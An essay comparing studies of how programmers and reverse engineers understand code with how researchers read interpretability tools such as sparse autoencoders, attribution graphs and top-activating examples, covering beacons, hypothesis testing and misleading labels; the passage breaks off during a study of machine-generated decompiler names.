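# What studies of how programmers understand code imply for people who use interpretability tools

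## Reading programs and reading neural networks

Program comprehension is the study of how people understand source code or the machine instructions it is compiled into. Researchers give programmers unfamiliar code and record what they do with it. Most of the ideas that still guide the field date from the 1980s. Interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, examines the numbers the network computes between input and output.

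People who use interpretability tools are in much the same position as a programmer reading a stranger's code. They look at pieces of a large system, guess what the pieces do, test some of the guesses, and at some point decide that they understand it. Researchers have run experiments on how programmers do this for more than forty years, but few experiments have studied interpretability researchers. If the two tasks are similar enough, the programming studies may help identify mistakes that interpretability researchers are prone to make.

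### How researchers study programmers

The practical reason to study how programmers read code is that they do so much of it. Siegmund (2016), in *Program Comprehension*, notes that developers spend most of their time working out what source code does, and that more than thirty years of research and new tools have not noticeably reduced that time.

Nobody can observe understanding directly. Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, calls it a construct, a concept people use to make sense of the behaviour they observe, and points out that the field has mostly left it undefined. In practice, comprehension means whatever an experiment's tasks measure. The main methods differ in which behaviour counts as evidence.

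In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking while they work on a task, and the researchers record, transcribe and analyse what they say. Shaft and Vessey used the method to compare how programmers read code from familiar and unfamiliar subject areas. Programmers who knew the subject stated hypotheses about the program, while those who did not drew inferences from the code. Letovsky filmed six professional developers thinking aloud as they added a feature to a project. The method comes closer than any other to capturing reasoning as it happens, but transcripts take a lot of work, and Siegmund reports that many researchers avoid the method for that reason.

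Recall tests assume that people remember best what they have understood. Shneiderman showed programmers a program with its statements either in working order or scrambled. They recalled the working version better, and more experienced programmers recalled it better still. Pennington used a subtler measure. Participants studied a program, then saw statements one at a time and decided whether each had been in it. They answered faster when a related statement had come just before, which suggested how they had grouped the code in memory.

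Fill-in-the-blank tests require more than memory. Soloway and Ehrlich removed one line from a short program and asked programmers to supply it, which they could do correctly only if they had understood the rest. In other tasks, participants explain what a piece of code does, and researchers score the answers by correctness and time. Boysen, for example, asked participants whether simple expressions such as x < 5 were true, and found that they processed true expressions faster than false ones.

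A controlled experiment uses such scores to compare two versions of a program, tool or language while everything else stays the same. Hanenberg's 2010 study of type systems, the rules by which a language keeps, say, numbers and text apart, tested whether checking these rules before a program runs affects development time. Hanenberg built a new language in two variants, along with a bare editing environment, so that no participant could benefit from already knowing the tools. This made the comparison cleaner, but the result may not hold for real languages. Siegmund and colleagues counted 39 factors that can influence such experiments, too many for anyone to control them all. Testing every combination, with two levels per factor and five participants per combination, would take about 2.7 trillion people.

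Field observation, in which researchers watch programmers at their ordinary jobs, gives up most experimental control in exchange for realism. Von Mayrhauser and Vans kept more control but still used a realistic task, having developers think aloud while doing maintenance on a system of more than 40,000 lines. The developers built several different models of the code and switched between them, which a test on a short snippet could easily have missed.

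Studies like these led to theories that programmers work down from a guess about a program's purpose or up from its individual statements, with the help of beacons. Beacons are familiar cues in code, such as a swap of two values, that suggest what the code does. Participants' own sense that they understood a program is a poor substitute for any of these measures. Psychologists use the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's belief that they understand how something works better than they do, which weakens when they have to explain it.

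### What an interpretability researcher looks at

A neural network does simple arithmetic in successive layers. Training sets its parameters, or weights, which then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. When Gemma-2 2B, a small language model from Google, processes the words "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", every layer produces a long list of numbers for each token (a word or fragment of a word), and nobody can read these lists directly.

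Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units inside the network that they take to represent something. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) report, in a joint overview by researchers from several AI organisations, that Gemma activates features for Texas on the Dallas prompt, although the prompt does not contain the word "Texas". Many single neurons make poor features because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. One hypothesis, superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them.

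A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a small number of active features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out the mathematics. The SAE approximates the activations h by Dz, where D is a large dictionary of directions and z is a list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

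‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over many inputs. The squared term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The other term penalises the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. An SAE might, for example, rewrite the long list of numbers at the word "Dallas" as a few dozen active features, with one for Texas among them.

This process produces features without names. To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at its top-activating examples, the inputs that activate it most strongly. For a Texas feature, these might be sentences about Houston, the Alamo or the state legislature in Austin. A person or a language model then writes a feature label, a short description of what the feature responds to, in this case "Texas".

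An attribution map, or saliency map, scores or colours parts of an input by their estimated influence on the model's output. A map of the Dallas prompt might colour "Dallas" and "capital" strongly and "in" hardly at all. For an image, one common technique estimates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Barez and colleagues point out that such maps identify which parts of the input matter but not what the network does with them.

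A circuit is a set of connected components inside a model that researchers think carries out one behaviour. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, gives the example of a car detector in a network that classifies images. The detector's weights connect it to earlier detectors for windows and wheels, and it responds when the windows are at the top and the wheels at the bottom.

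An attribution graph shows how features influence one another and the output on one input. The graph for the Dallas prompt has a path from "Dallas" through the Texas features to features that promote the word "Austin", and also some direct paths from Dallas to Austin. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw such graphs in *Circuit Tracing* by training a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to imitate part of the network's computation with sparse features. They replace that part with the transcoder to get a "replacement model" whose steps run through features that people can inspect. The strength of an edge is the source feature's activation multiplied by the weight that connects it to the target, and the edges into a feature add up to its total input.

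Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, but the remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers make this manageable by grouping similar features. The interface of *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for this kind of work, is a fair example of what they see. For each feature, it shows the tokens that activate it most, representative passages of text and an automatically generated explanation. It also has tools for joining features into clusters.

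The same interface also lets users intervene on a model, which means changing its internal activity to see what happens to its output. One kind of intervention, ablation, removes a component's contribution. Hanna and Mueller found features in another small model, Llama 3.2 1B, that track where clauses end. The fragment "Because the suspect changed the file" can continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded", and intervening on these features changed how the model continued it.

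There are two ways to judge an explanation in any of these forms. Faithfulness is how well it matches what the model computes, not how plausible it sounds. Simulatability is how well a person can use the explanation to predict what the model will do on new inputs. Measuring simulatability is the closest interpretability comes to the tests Soloway and Ehrlich gave programmers.

### Where the comparison comes from

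The comparison between neural networks and programs is common mostly because of Olah, who credits Voss and colleagues with an earlier version. Olah's essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, or binary, and interpretability to reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code.

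| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Parameters |
| Processor or virtual machine that runs it | Architecture |
| Program state, or memory | Activations |
| Variable, or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

Olah draws two lessons from the table. One concerns the number of possible inputs, which grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so nobody could understand a large program or a network by going through its inputs. Reverse engineers can still understand a program because its code is a compact description of what it does on every input. A network's parameters are also a finite description, so someone who could read them wouldn't need to go through the inputs either.

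The other lesson is that a reader must know what the variables stand for to understand a statement such as y = x + 5. A reverse engineer has no variable names, and must first decide how to divide the program's memory into variables and then work out what each one means. Activations pose almost the same problem, which is why Olah regards the search for understandable features as arguably the central task of the field. A program whose memory did not divide into coherent variables would be far harder to read than one written as a single giant function.

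In the talk, Olah explains that software developers start from goals, write source code and compile it, whereas training turns a goal directly into parameters. "There was never anything like source code in the middle", and interpretability aims to produce it. When audience members asked about the generated pictures that show what a neuron responds to, Olah answered that the pictures work like variable names and that the weights are the code. By early 2023 the comparison with software had become a standard way to introduce the field. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, began with it when asked on the podcast AXRP (2023) what mechanistic interpretability is.

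Researchers who take this approach commonly divide the work into three steps. They decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the description, returning to an earlier step if it fails. With the Dallas prompt, the transcoder decomposes the network, "Texas" describes a feature, and an intervention on that feature could validate the description. A reverse engineer follows the same steps when dividing up memory, naming a variable, and running the program to check the name.

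The description is a hypothesis, so people testing it are prone to the errors that psychologists have found in hypothesis testing. One is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice and believe evidence for a hypothesis one already holds. Another is relying only on positive tests, which are tests of cases where the effect should occur if the hypothesis is true. A researcher who tried the Texas feature only on sentences about Texas would be doing this, and would never find out that the feature also responds to Oklahoma.

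### Where the comparison is weak

A programmer chooses the structure and names in a program, usually with a later reader in mind, and writes common operations in common ways. A reader can therefore ask what the programmer was trying to do and expect an answer. Nobody wrote the parameters of a neural network, because, as Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

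Code also has a specification, if only an informal one. Letovsky held that a programmer's mental model describes the program's goals, its actions and data, and how those actions and data achieve the goals. A language model's basic training objective, to predict the next token, is the same for geography, rhyme and arithmetic, so it does little to explain what a particular component is for. Researchers at the company Goodfire ran into this problem when they studied how GPT-2, an early language model, completes the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". One feature they found promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help the model pick a later year. A programmer who found a line of code that didn't serve the program's goal would suspect a bug or a misreading, but a feature like this in a network may be neither.

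The rules of a programming language determine exactly what each statement does. A network's arithmetic is also exact, but researchers read the network in terms of features, and no comparable rules determine what each feature does. Researchers have not agreed on what a feature is. Olah considers defining it as a meaningful property of the input, but this would exclude any feature that humans do not understand. Olah also considers defining it as any function of the input, but then a detector for "cars and cats" would be as much a feature as a detector for cars. Olah prefers to say that features are the independent units into which a representation can be decomposed, and concedes that this is fuzzy.

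The parts of a network may also serve several functions at once, whereas most bytes in a computer's memory stand for a single thing. Polysemantic neurons are the best-known case. Several pathways can also serve the same function, so an ablation that changes nothing does not prove that the component had no function, since another may have compensated for its loss. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain, and components outside it may still matter.

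Unlike a programmer, who reads the program itself, the user of an attribution graph reads an approximation of the model. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of their test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. They can add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly on any single prompt, but the approximation may still reach the output by a different mechanism. They check for this with interventions, and the results have generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations. The graphs also omit how the network's attention mechanism decides which earlier words to draw information from. When the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that its real contribution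 ran through attention.

Lindsey and colleagues add that a graph is an "execution trace", a record of one run. It can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. For addition, the trace may look very different from the general method. Other work suggests that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry, while the graphs contain features that resemble entries in a lookup table. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) accordingly describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps behind an output.

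For reasons like these, Lindsey and colleagues think the study of models has more in common with biology than with engineering or computer science. A model's mechanisms, like an organism's, emerge without anyone intending them. This description of models is hard to dispute, and the comparison also gives due weight to observing their behavior from the outside, which has produced many of the field's discoveries. But an interpretability researcher with access to a model can read every number in it, change any of them, and run the same input again. Programmers have this kind of access to what they study and most biologists lack it, so the similarity to programming matters a good deal for questions about how people form and test hypotheses.

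### Reverse engineers as the closer case

Compiled programs differ from source code in many of the same ways that neural networks do. The compiler has usually discarded the comments and variable names, and the analyst, who may be examining malicious software, often has no specification and no author to ask. Evidence from interviews with reverse engineers should therefore carry over better than evidence about programmers who read well-named source code. The fit is still loose because, unlike a network, a compiled program began as source code that somebody wrote, and traces of that person's intentions survive in it. Olah guesses in the talk that any interesting network is probably harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but admits to not knowing much about how people reverse engineer ordinary software.

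A reverse engineer with nearly seven years in IT security and three in research on automated methods has objected to how interpretability researchers use the comparison, arguing that they focus too much on the human analyst's skill. Manual reverse engineering is feasible only because decades of tool-building have automated so much of the work. Programs such as IDA, Ghidra and Binary Ninja first run an automatic analysis, which can take hours on a large binary. They map the order in which instructions can run and the routes data can take, then produce something close to readable C code. Further analysis can detect that a complicated series of instructions only copies a string of text, and replace it with a single step. The analyst can then work at a comfortable level of abstraction and drop to a lower one when necessary.

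Another reverse engineer doubted that this had taken decades, since computer scientists have described computation with graphs from the beginning. The reply was that graphs had always been available, but that good tools let beginners do basic work and save experts a lot of time.

The objection is strong, and interpretability has partly answered it. SAEs, automatic labels and attribution graphs are attempts to supply the missing tools, and by the time of the overview by Lindsey and colleagues, users of the public website Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs. These tools do not yet deserve as much trust as decompilers. A decompiler relies on a processor's documented instructions and on how compilers usually behave. Compilers tend to keep a routine in one place and call it from elsewhere, whereas a network may well spread the same operation over many places. A transcoder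 has to learn its units from data, and its user can't look up whether it has learned the right ones. When something in an attribution graph makes no sense, the problem may be the researcher's hypothesis, the tool, or the expectation that the model should make sense at that point, and the researcher can't tell which from the graph alone.

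## Forming a first hypothesis from familiar cues

Users of a decompiler or an attribution graph have to guess what its output means. Programmers tend to guess early, often from a name or a few lines they recognise, and the guess affects what they read next. Much of the theory of program comprehension is an attempt to explain where that first guess comes from.

### Top-down and bottom-up reading

In 1978 Ruven Brooks sketched what researchers now call the top-down model of program comprehension, and in 1983 he worked it out in detail. In this model, a program is the last in a chain of translations, and programmers understand it by reconstructing the chain. Von Mayrhauser and Vans (1995), in *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*, illustrate the model with a program that manages inventory. The chain starts with physical goods that have a size and a cost. Accounting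 rules add overheads such as storage. The rules are then translated into mathematical formulas, and the formulas into statements in a programming language.

The reader starts from a primary hypothesis, a vague description of what the whole program does. According to Wyrich, Brooks thought that this hypothesis forms as soon as the reader learns anything about the program, and that its quality depends on how well the reader knows the subject. The reader then splits it into narrower hypotheses until each is specific enough to check against the code by looking for beacons. For example, someone who suspects that a program sorts its records will look for a swap of two values inside a loop. A hypothesis fails if the reader can't find code to support it, if the same code fits a rival hypothesis equally well, or if some code remains unexplained.

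Shneiderman and Mayer described the opposite route in 1979. In their account, programmers work out what small groups of statements do, combine these chunks into larger ones, and reach the purpose of the program last. *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986) reports the best-known test of which route experts take. The participants were 80 professional programmers, half working in COBOL and half in FORTRAN. Each studied eight 15-line fragments for four and a half minutes apiece and answered yes-or-no questions about them. They also took Pennington's recognition test for single statements.

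In that test, Pennington mainly studied how recognition of a statement depended on the one shown just before it. One fragment computed the average size of customers' orders. Its opening block contained a statement that set the order total to zero and another that read the first record. A later statement added each order to the total. It belonged to the same plan, a standard pattern of statements for reaching a goal, as the statement that set the total to zero. If programmers group statements in memory by the order in which they run, pairing the two statements from the opening block should speed up recognition more than pairing the two from the same plan. If they group statements by purpose, the opposite should happen.

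Order of execution had the stronger effect. Programmers recognised a statement 105 milliseconds faster after one from the same block than after one from the same plan. This difference is small compared with the 2.7 seconds or so that a correct response took, but it rose to 237 milliseconds among the quarter of programmers who had understood the fragments best. The questions gave a similar result. Participants got 15% of questions about single operations wrong, 21% of those about order of execution, and 34% of those about the program's function, such as whether it would compute an average. Guessing would have produced 50%. Even after several minutes with 15 lines of code, experienced professionals often didn't know what the code was for.

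Pennington concluded that readers first build a program model, which covers what runs and in what order, and only later a situation model, which relates the code to things in the world. In the situation model, "pcboards = pcboards - sold" means that the stock of PC boards has fallen by the number sold. The fragments had no surrounding program or documentation, which may have forced people to read from the bottom up. Pennington therefore had 40 of the same programmers study and modify a 200-line program. They again understood its procedures first, although their task seemed to affect what dominated their understanding later.

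Letovsky's recordings of developers at work suggested that readers take whichever approach looks most useful at the moment. Letovsky called their hypotheses conjectures and sorted them by the question they answer. A "what" conjecture classifies something, such as identifying a variable as a counter. A "how" conjecture proposes how the program achieves a goal, and a "why" conjecture proposes a purpose for a function or a design choice. Conjectures range from wild guesses to near certainty. Readers can also know that a program has some goal without having found the code that achieves it, and Letovsky's model includes such gaps.

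The integrated model of von Mayrhauser and Vans combines these ideas. It has a top-down process, a process that builds the program model, another that builds the situation model, and a store of knowledge that all three use. The programmer can switch between these processes at any time. Suppose a programmer reading line by line notices a swap. The swap suggests sorting, so the programmer switches to the top-down process and searches for whatever else a sort would need. If the search turns up unfamiliar code, the programmer goes back to reading line by line.

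The integrated model fits what people do, but it allows for so much that it is hard to see what observation would count against it. The evidence behind its parts was also limited at the time. The researchers who proposed it counted only one experiment that had used a program of more than 40,000 lines, and two that had used medium-sized programs. The basic picture has nonetheless lasted. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) still describes developers as switching between top-down and bottom-up reading according to task and context, with top-down reading the more efficient. It adds that, after decades of research, it remains unclear how experience and knowledge make comprehension efficient.

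### Experiments on conventions and beacons

Experience gives programmers expectations about code. In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Soloway and Ehrlich proposed that experts know a stock of plans and the "rules of programming discourse", the conventions for combining plans into programs. For example, a program should not contain code that never runs, and it should update a variable in the same way as it first set it.

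Their fill-in-the-blank experiment tested this on 139 students, 94 novices and 45 more advanced. Each short program came in a conventional version and one that broke a convention, and nobody told the participants what the program was for. In one unconventional version, a variable called Max held the smallest number so far. The advanced group did much better than the novices on the conventional programs, but their scores fell almost to the novices' level on the unconventional ones, which were just as valid. Much of the advanced group's advantage evidently came from knowing what to expect. In a later experiment, programmers predicted the exact output of ten small Python programs. Experience usually helped, but it could hurt performance significantly where related statements did not fit together the way experienced readers assumed.

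Susan Wiedenbeck studied beacons more directly in experiments published in 1986, in which programmers studied a short sorting program and then wrote down as much of it as they could remember. Experienced programmers recalled the lines that swapped two values much better than the other lines, whereas novices did not. This indicates that experts treat the swap as special, but perhaps only because it is a familiar group of lines and so easy to remember. Wiedenbeck's experiments published in 1991 come closer to showing that the beacon produces the hypothesis. A program with a beacon was easier to understand at first sight than one without, and a swap inserted where it did not belong misled experienced readers about what the program did, which Wiedenbeck called false comprehension.

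All these studies relied on the researchers' intuition about which lines were beacons. In *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers*, Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002) tried to let programmers identify them. They used binary search, which finds a value in an ordered list by repeatedly halving the part still to be searched. First, 45 programmers rated how likely each of several lines was to come from a binary search program. The line that named the function scored highest. Advanced programmers rated the line that calculates the midpoint, m := (x + y) div 2, lower than intermediate programmers did, even though every binary search needs something like it. Crosby and colleagues suggest that the advanced group knew the same line could appear in other kinds of program.

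Next, 30 intermediate and advanced programmers saw single lines and had to decide which of three programs each came from. For the binary search lines, the advanced group was right 66% of the time and the intermediate group 63%, which is not a significant difference, but the advanced group answered significantly faster. In the last experiment, an eye tracker recorded where 19 people looked as they read a complete program. The more experienced readers concentrated on the informative parts, while novices looked at everything about equally.

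The midpoint result is the most interesting of these, but also one of the less certain. Across all the lines in the rating experiment, the interaction between expertise and line was not significant, and the researchers offered their explanation after seeing the data. If they are right, experts have learned both what a cue suggests and how often that suggestion is wrong. Someone who knows only that binary searches contain midpoint calculations will sometimes mistake other code that calculates a midpoint for a binary search.

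Cues also mislead when they are accurate but incomplete. Letovsky and Soloway (1986), in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, studied plans whose parts are spread across a program. A maintainer who sees one part and infers the rest from local clues can get it wrong, and maintainers are usually under pressure to finish the change rather than read further.

### How reverse engineers make a first guess

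Reverse engineers often have no meaningful names or comments to read, so their work shows what people use when the usual beacons are missing. Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, interviewed 16 reverse engineers with at least three years' experience. Each chose a program they had recently analysed and went through the analysis again while the interviewer, also an experienced reverse engineer, asked about their decisions.

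The researchers derived a three-phase model from these sessions. In the first phase, overview, 15 of the 16 analysts began by listing the text stored in the program and its calls to outside software, and seven ran it to see what it did. One of them saw a pop-up about the limits of the free version, guessed that the program was checking its licence over the web, and searched the code for the pop-up's wording to find the check. In the second phase, sub-component scanning, analysts skim the parts that look promising. In the third, focused experimentation, they test specific hypotheses, usually by running the program under chosen conditions, and take the results back to the scanning phase.

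Participants found most of the beacons while scanning. One analyst of malicious software saw the addresses of Microsoft, Google and Bing, then code that requested a web page, then a comparison with a constant. Each means little alone, but together they looked like code the analyst had seen before, which checks whether a machine is online. Twelve participants drew inferences from such sequences. Thirteen recognised patterns in how control moved through the code, and eight found clues in the compiler's choice of instructions. One of them could skip several instructions at the start of a function after recognising that they only saved values for later.

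Knowing what to skip seems to be a large part of skill in reverse engineering. Mantovani and colleagues recorded nearly 300 hours of work by 72 novice and expert reverse engineers, and found that the experts were quicker to identify what they could ignore. *Toward Improving Binary Program Comprehension via Embodied Immersion* (Brown, Mulder and Mulder, 2024) describes the study in its survey of research on how people understand compiled programs.

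Votipka and colleagues did not measure how often first guesses were right. Their participants were also retracing work they had already finished, so they may have left out some false starts, even though the interviewer encouraged them to include speculative steps. The model is therefore better evidence about the order in which experts look at things than about how well the method works. The researchers consider the overview phase specific to reverse engineering, because a developer fixing a bug usually knows roughly where to look. An interpretability researcher who opens a page about a single feature also skips this phase, but doesn't know where the feature fits in, as a developer would.

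### Top-activating examples as beacons

The researcher finds a set of top-activating examples on that page, usually at the top. They work much like beacons, and the guess they prompt, such as "Texas", is a "what" conjecture in Letovsky's terms. The examples are much less helpful for working out how the network computes the feature or why later layers use it.

A swap is part of the program's mechanism, whereas a top-activating example is only an input to the network, and it can contain things the feature doesn't respond to. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that detects birds' beaks. Photographs of birds often contain grass, so the network's grass-related activity rises along with its beak-related activity. Someone looking at the photographs, or at a picture generated from that activity, may conclude that the neuron responds partly to grass.

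Several experiments in the early 2020s measured how much people learn from such examples. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed participants images that strongly activated one unit of an image-classifying network, then asked which of two new images would also activate it strongly. The examples were either photographs or feature visualisations, which are images that a computer generates to activate the unit as much as possible. Participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with feature visualisations, compared with 50% for guessing. With only one photograph as an example, they chose correctly 73% of the time.

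Those are good scores, but the task was easy. One of the new images activated the unit very strongly and the other hardly at all, so a rough idea of the theme would usually be enough. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) set a harder task. They covered one square patch of an image, then a different one, and asked which change would affect the unit's activation more, so participants had to know which part of the image the unit was responding to. They were right 60% of the time with no examples, 68% with feature visualisations, and 66 to 67% with alternatives such as photographs. Examples that had made it easy to recognise another strongly activating image improved accuracy by less than ten percentage points when people had to identify what was causing the activation.

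A third study, *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann et al., 2023), compared nine image networks using more than 130,000 responses. None of the newer networks had units easier to interpret than those of GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. These experiments used images and predate the widespread use of SAEs, so the percentages probably don't apply to SAE features in a current language model. But the gap between recognising and explaining may well carry over, because it comes from what the examples contain.

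Later work has improved the pictures more than it has changed the method. Feature visualisations of larger networks tend to fill up with repeated patterns. VITAL instead generates an image whose internal activity resembles the network's activity on real images. It gives more weight to activity relevant to the neuron under study, which should suppress irrelevant content such as grass. Görgün and colleagues report that this made the visualisations more understandable and more accurate on a range of measures, including a user study. For neurons inside the network, however, the researchers chose real image patches that activate the neuron strongly, so a viewer still sees only what produces the neuron's strongest responses within the researchers' image collection.

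### One neuron with several apparent meanings

That collection can matter a great deal, as Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran a collection of sentences through BERT, a Google language model that represents a sentence as long lists of numbers, and looked at the sentences that activated one neuron most. These shared an obvious theme, which would normally have become the neuron's label. When the researchers used sentences from another source, the top sentences for the same neuron also shared an obvious theme, but a different one.

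The explanation is geometrical. Write h(x) for the list of numbers that BERT produces for a sentence x, and w for the direction under study, which may be a single neuron or a combination of several. The activation is then

a(x) = w · h(x),

and the researcher sees the few sentences in a dataset D for which a(x) is largest. The list therefore depends on D as well as on w. If each sentence is a point in space, a dataset is a cloud of points, and the top sentences are the ones at the edge of the cloud in direction w. BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, so the sentences at any one edge are likely to resemble each other. Another dataset covers a different slice of English and forms a cloud of another shape somewhere else, with different sentences at its edge.

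For example, a neuron might activate most strongly on questions about money in a collection of web forum questions, but on descriptions of battles in a collection of encyclopedia sentences. A researcher with only the forum data would call it a money neuron, and more forum data would seem to confirm the label.

In this situation a clear theme is weak evidence, because the examples could well have had one anyway. By Bayes' rule, seeing a theme multiplies the odds that a feature has a single meaning by

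P(theme | single meaning) / P(theme | no single meaning).

Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of features with a single meaning produce a themed list, and so do 80% of features without one. A themed list is then only about 1.2 times as likely to come from a feature with a single meaning, so seeing one should hardly raise the researcher's confidence. The advanced programmers in the binary search experiment may have reasoned similarly when they rated the midpoint line lower, since they would have known that it also appears in other programs.

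Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same effect for combinations of neurons, so it isn't limited to neurons that respond to several things. They recommend testing hypotheses on more than one dataset. SAE features may be less vulnerable, since each is active on relatively few inputs, but their top-activating examples still come from a particular dataset. A feature that looks like "Texas" in news articles might look like something else in code.

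In both the illusion and Wiedenbeck's false comprehension, a familiar cue leads a competent reader to the wrong hypothesis. But a programmer who mistakes a program for a sorting program can run it on an unsorted list and see the mistake at once. With BERT, the natural next step was to read more examples from the same dataset, which would have strengthened the mistaken belief.

### Learning which cues to trust

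Experienced programmers respond to beacons much more strongly than novices do, so people must acquire beacons through practice. Votipka and colleagues connect this with Gary Klein's theory that experts recognise elements of a situation and judge it by similar cases they have met before. Klein and others found this pattern in firefighters, military officers and medical professionals. Judging by earlier cases can only work well if the experts found out what those cases really were. Programmers' cues may therefore be reliable because they could check the purpose of the code they learned from, but this is less well supported than the claim that they learned the cues through practice.

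The claim that checking makes the cues reliable has less direct support. None of the beacon experiments varied how much feedback programmers had received while learning. Programmers also write code themselves and share conventions with the people whose code they read, so a beacon may be reliable because authors keep using it in the same way. If that is the main reason, feedback alone would not give interpretability researchers equally good cues, because no author makes a network's features follow a convention. Training might still produce some regularities that researchers could learn, such as the edge and curve detectors found in many image networks.

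A programmer who misreads a function often finds out without trying, when a test fails or a colleague objects, but a researcher who labels a feature wrongly may never find out. The researcher can then become quicker and more confident at spotting themes without becoming more accurate. Researchers can easily test a label, because the model will compute a feature's activation on any input, but they have to choose to run the test.

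The prediction experiments suggest a way to test first guesses routinely. After writing down a guess, a researcher could predict the feature's activation on new inputs and then see the real values. The inputs should come from several datasets and include weak and middling activations, because the extreme choices made the task in the Borowski experiment easy. Over hundreds of features, the researcher would learn which kinds of theme tend to predict activations accurately, much as a programmer learns that midpoint calculations also occur outside binary searches.

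Researchers could also mix in decoys by having a tool sometimes show the top-activating examples for a random direction, without marking it as random. Users would find out how often they see a convincing theme in something that training never produced as a feature. They could then estimate the denominator in the ratio above, which they can't do by practicing on real features.

To practice, someone can write a small program, compile it into the weights of a network, and check their guesses against the source code. But trained networks may look quite different from compiled ones, so cues learned on tidy, compiled examples might fail on trained networks, as experts' expectations failed on Soloway and Ehrlich's unconventional programs.

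Most of this would teach people to predict what a feature responds to. Pennington's programmers had the most difficulty working out what the code was for, and top-activating examples give very little feedback on a feature's purpose. To learn cues for purpose, a researcher would have to guess how the model's output will change when the feature is switched off, then switch it off and check the guess.

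## Names for variables and labels for features

When programmers work out what a variable holds, they often record the answer in its name. Interpretability researchers do the same when they label a feature. A reverse engineer might rename a1 to "tree", and a researcher might call a feature "Texas". Later readers see the name but may never see the evidence for it, so they start with someone else's hypothesis instead of forming their own.

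### Helpful, misleading and meaningless names

Avidan and Feitelson (2017), in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, measured how much variable names help programmers understand code. Nine professional developers tried to work out what six short Java functions from widely used libraries did. The experimenters hid the function names so that they couldn't give away the purpose. For each function, one group saw the original variable names. The other group saw a, b, c and so on, explained what they thought the code did, and then got the original names in two stages.

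Developers understood three of the six functions significantly faster with the original names. One of these functions reverses part of a list. Developers who had the names from the start took 2.5 to 8 minutes to understand it, and those who began with single letters took 7 to 19. The names also helped developers notice details. A "-1" in the code makes the reversal stop one place before the end position it receives. Everyone who began with single letters missed this until they saw the name endIndexExclusive. One of them had noticed the "-1" at the beginning but had not accounted for it correctly.

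The original names made two other functions harder to understand. One replaces individual characters, such as every "a" with "x" and every "b" with "y" at once. Two of its inputs were named searchChars and replaceChars. Three of the four developers who saw these names at the start thought the function replaced one whole string with another, and two of them never changed their minds. Everyone who began with single-letter names got it right. In the other function, a variable held a number, though its name suggested text. One developer with the original names gave up after 21 minutes and another gave a wrong answer, while everyone who began with single-letter names succeeded. Avidan and Feitelson had not picked these functions for their bad names, and they suspect that such names are common.

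Each group had only about four developers. The experiment also doesn't quite compare bad names with no names. The single-letter group apparently understood the character-replacing function only after seeing some of the real names, so some of them may have seen the misleading ones. By then they had spent several minutes with the code, and reading it before the names may have kept them from being misled.

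Other experiments on naming have given mixed results. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, 88 Java developers found an error in a program's behavior about 14% faster when its names were descriptive than when they were shorter and vaguer. The benefit was clear only for the more experienced developers, and it did not appear when developers looked for syntax errors, which they could find without understanding the code. *Meaningful Identifier Names* (2017) found no significant effect of variable names on how well people could modify functions. Its survey found that people strongly associate certain letters with certain meanings, so even a single-letter name isn't entirely neutral.

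### Machine-generated names in decompiled code

A decompiler usually shows placeholders such as a1 and v5 instead of the original variable names. Researchers have trained models to suggest better names. One of them, DIRTY, predicts each variable's name and type (the kind of value it holds). Its suggestions are more like feature labels than a programmer's own names are, because DIRTY infers them from the compiled program without access to what the programmer intended.

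In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025) tested whether the suggestions help people. All 40 participants had some experience of reverse engineering, and 30 were students. Each participant answered two questions about each of four short functions. For each function, the researchers randomly assigned the participant either the plain output of the Hex-Rays decompiler or the same output with DIRTY's names and types.

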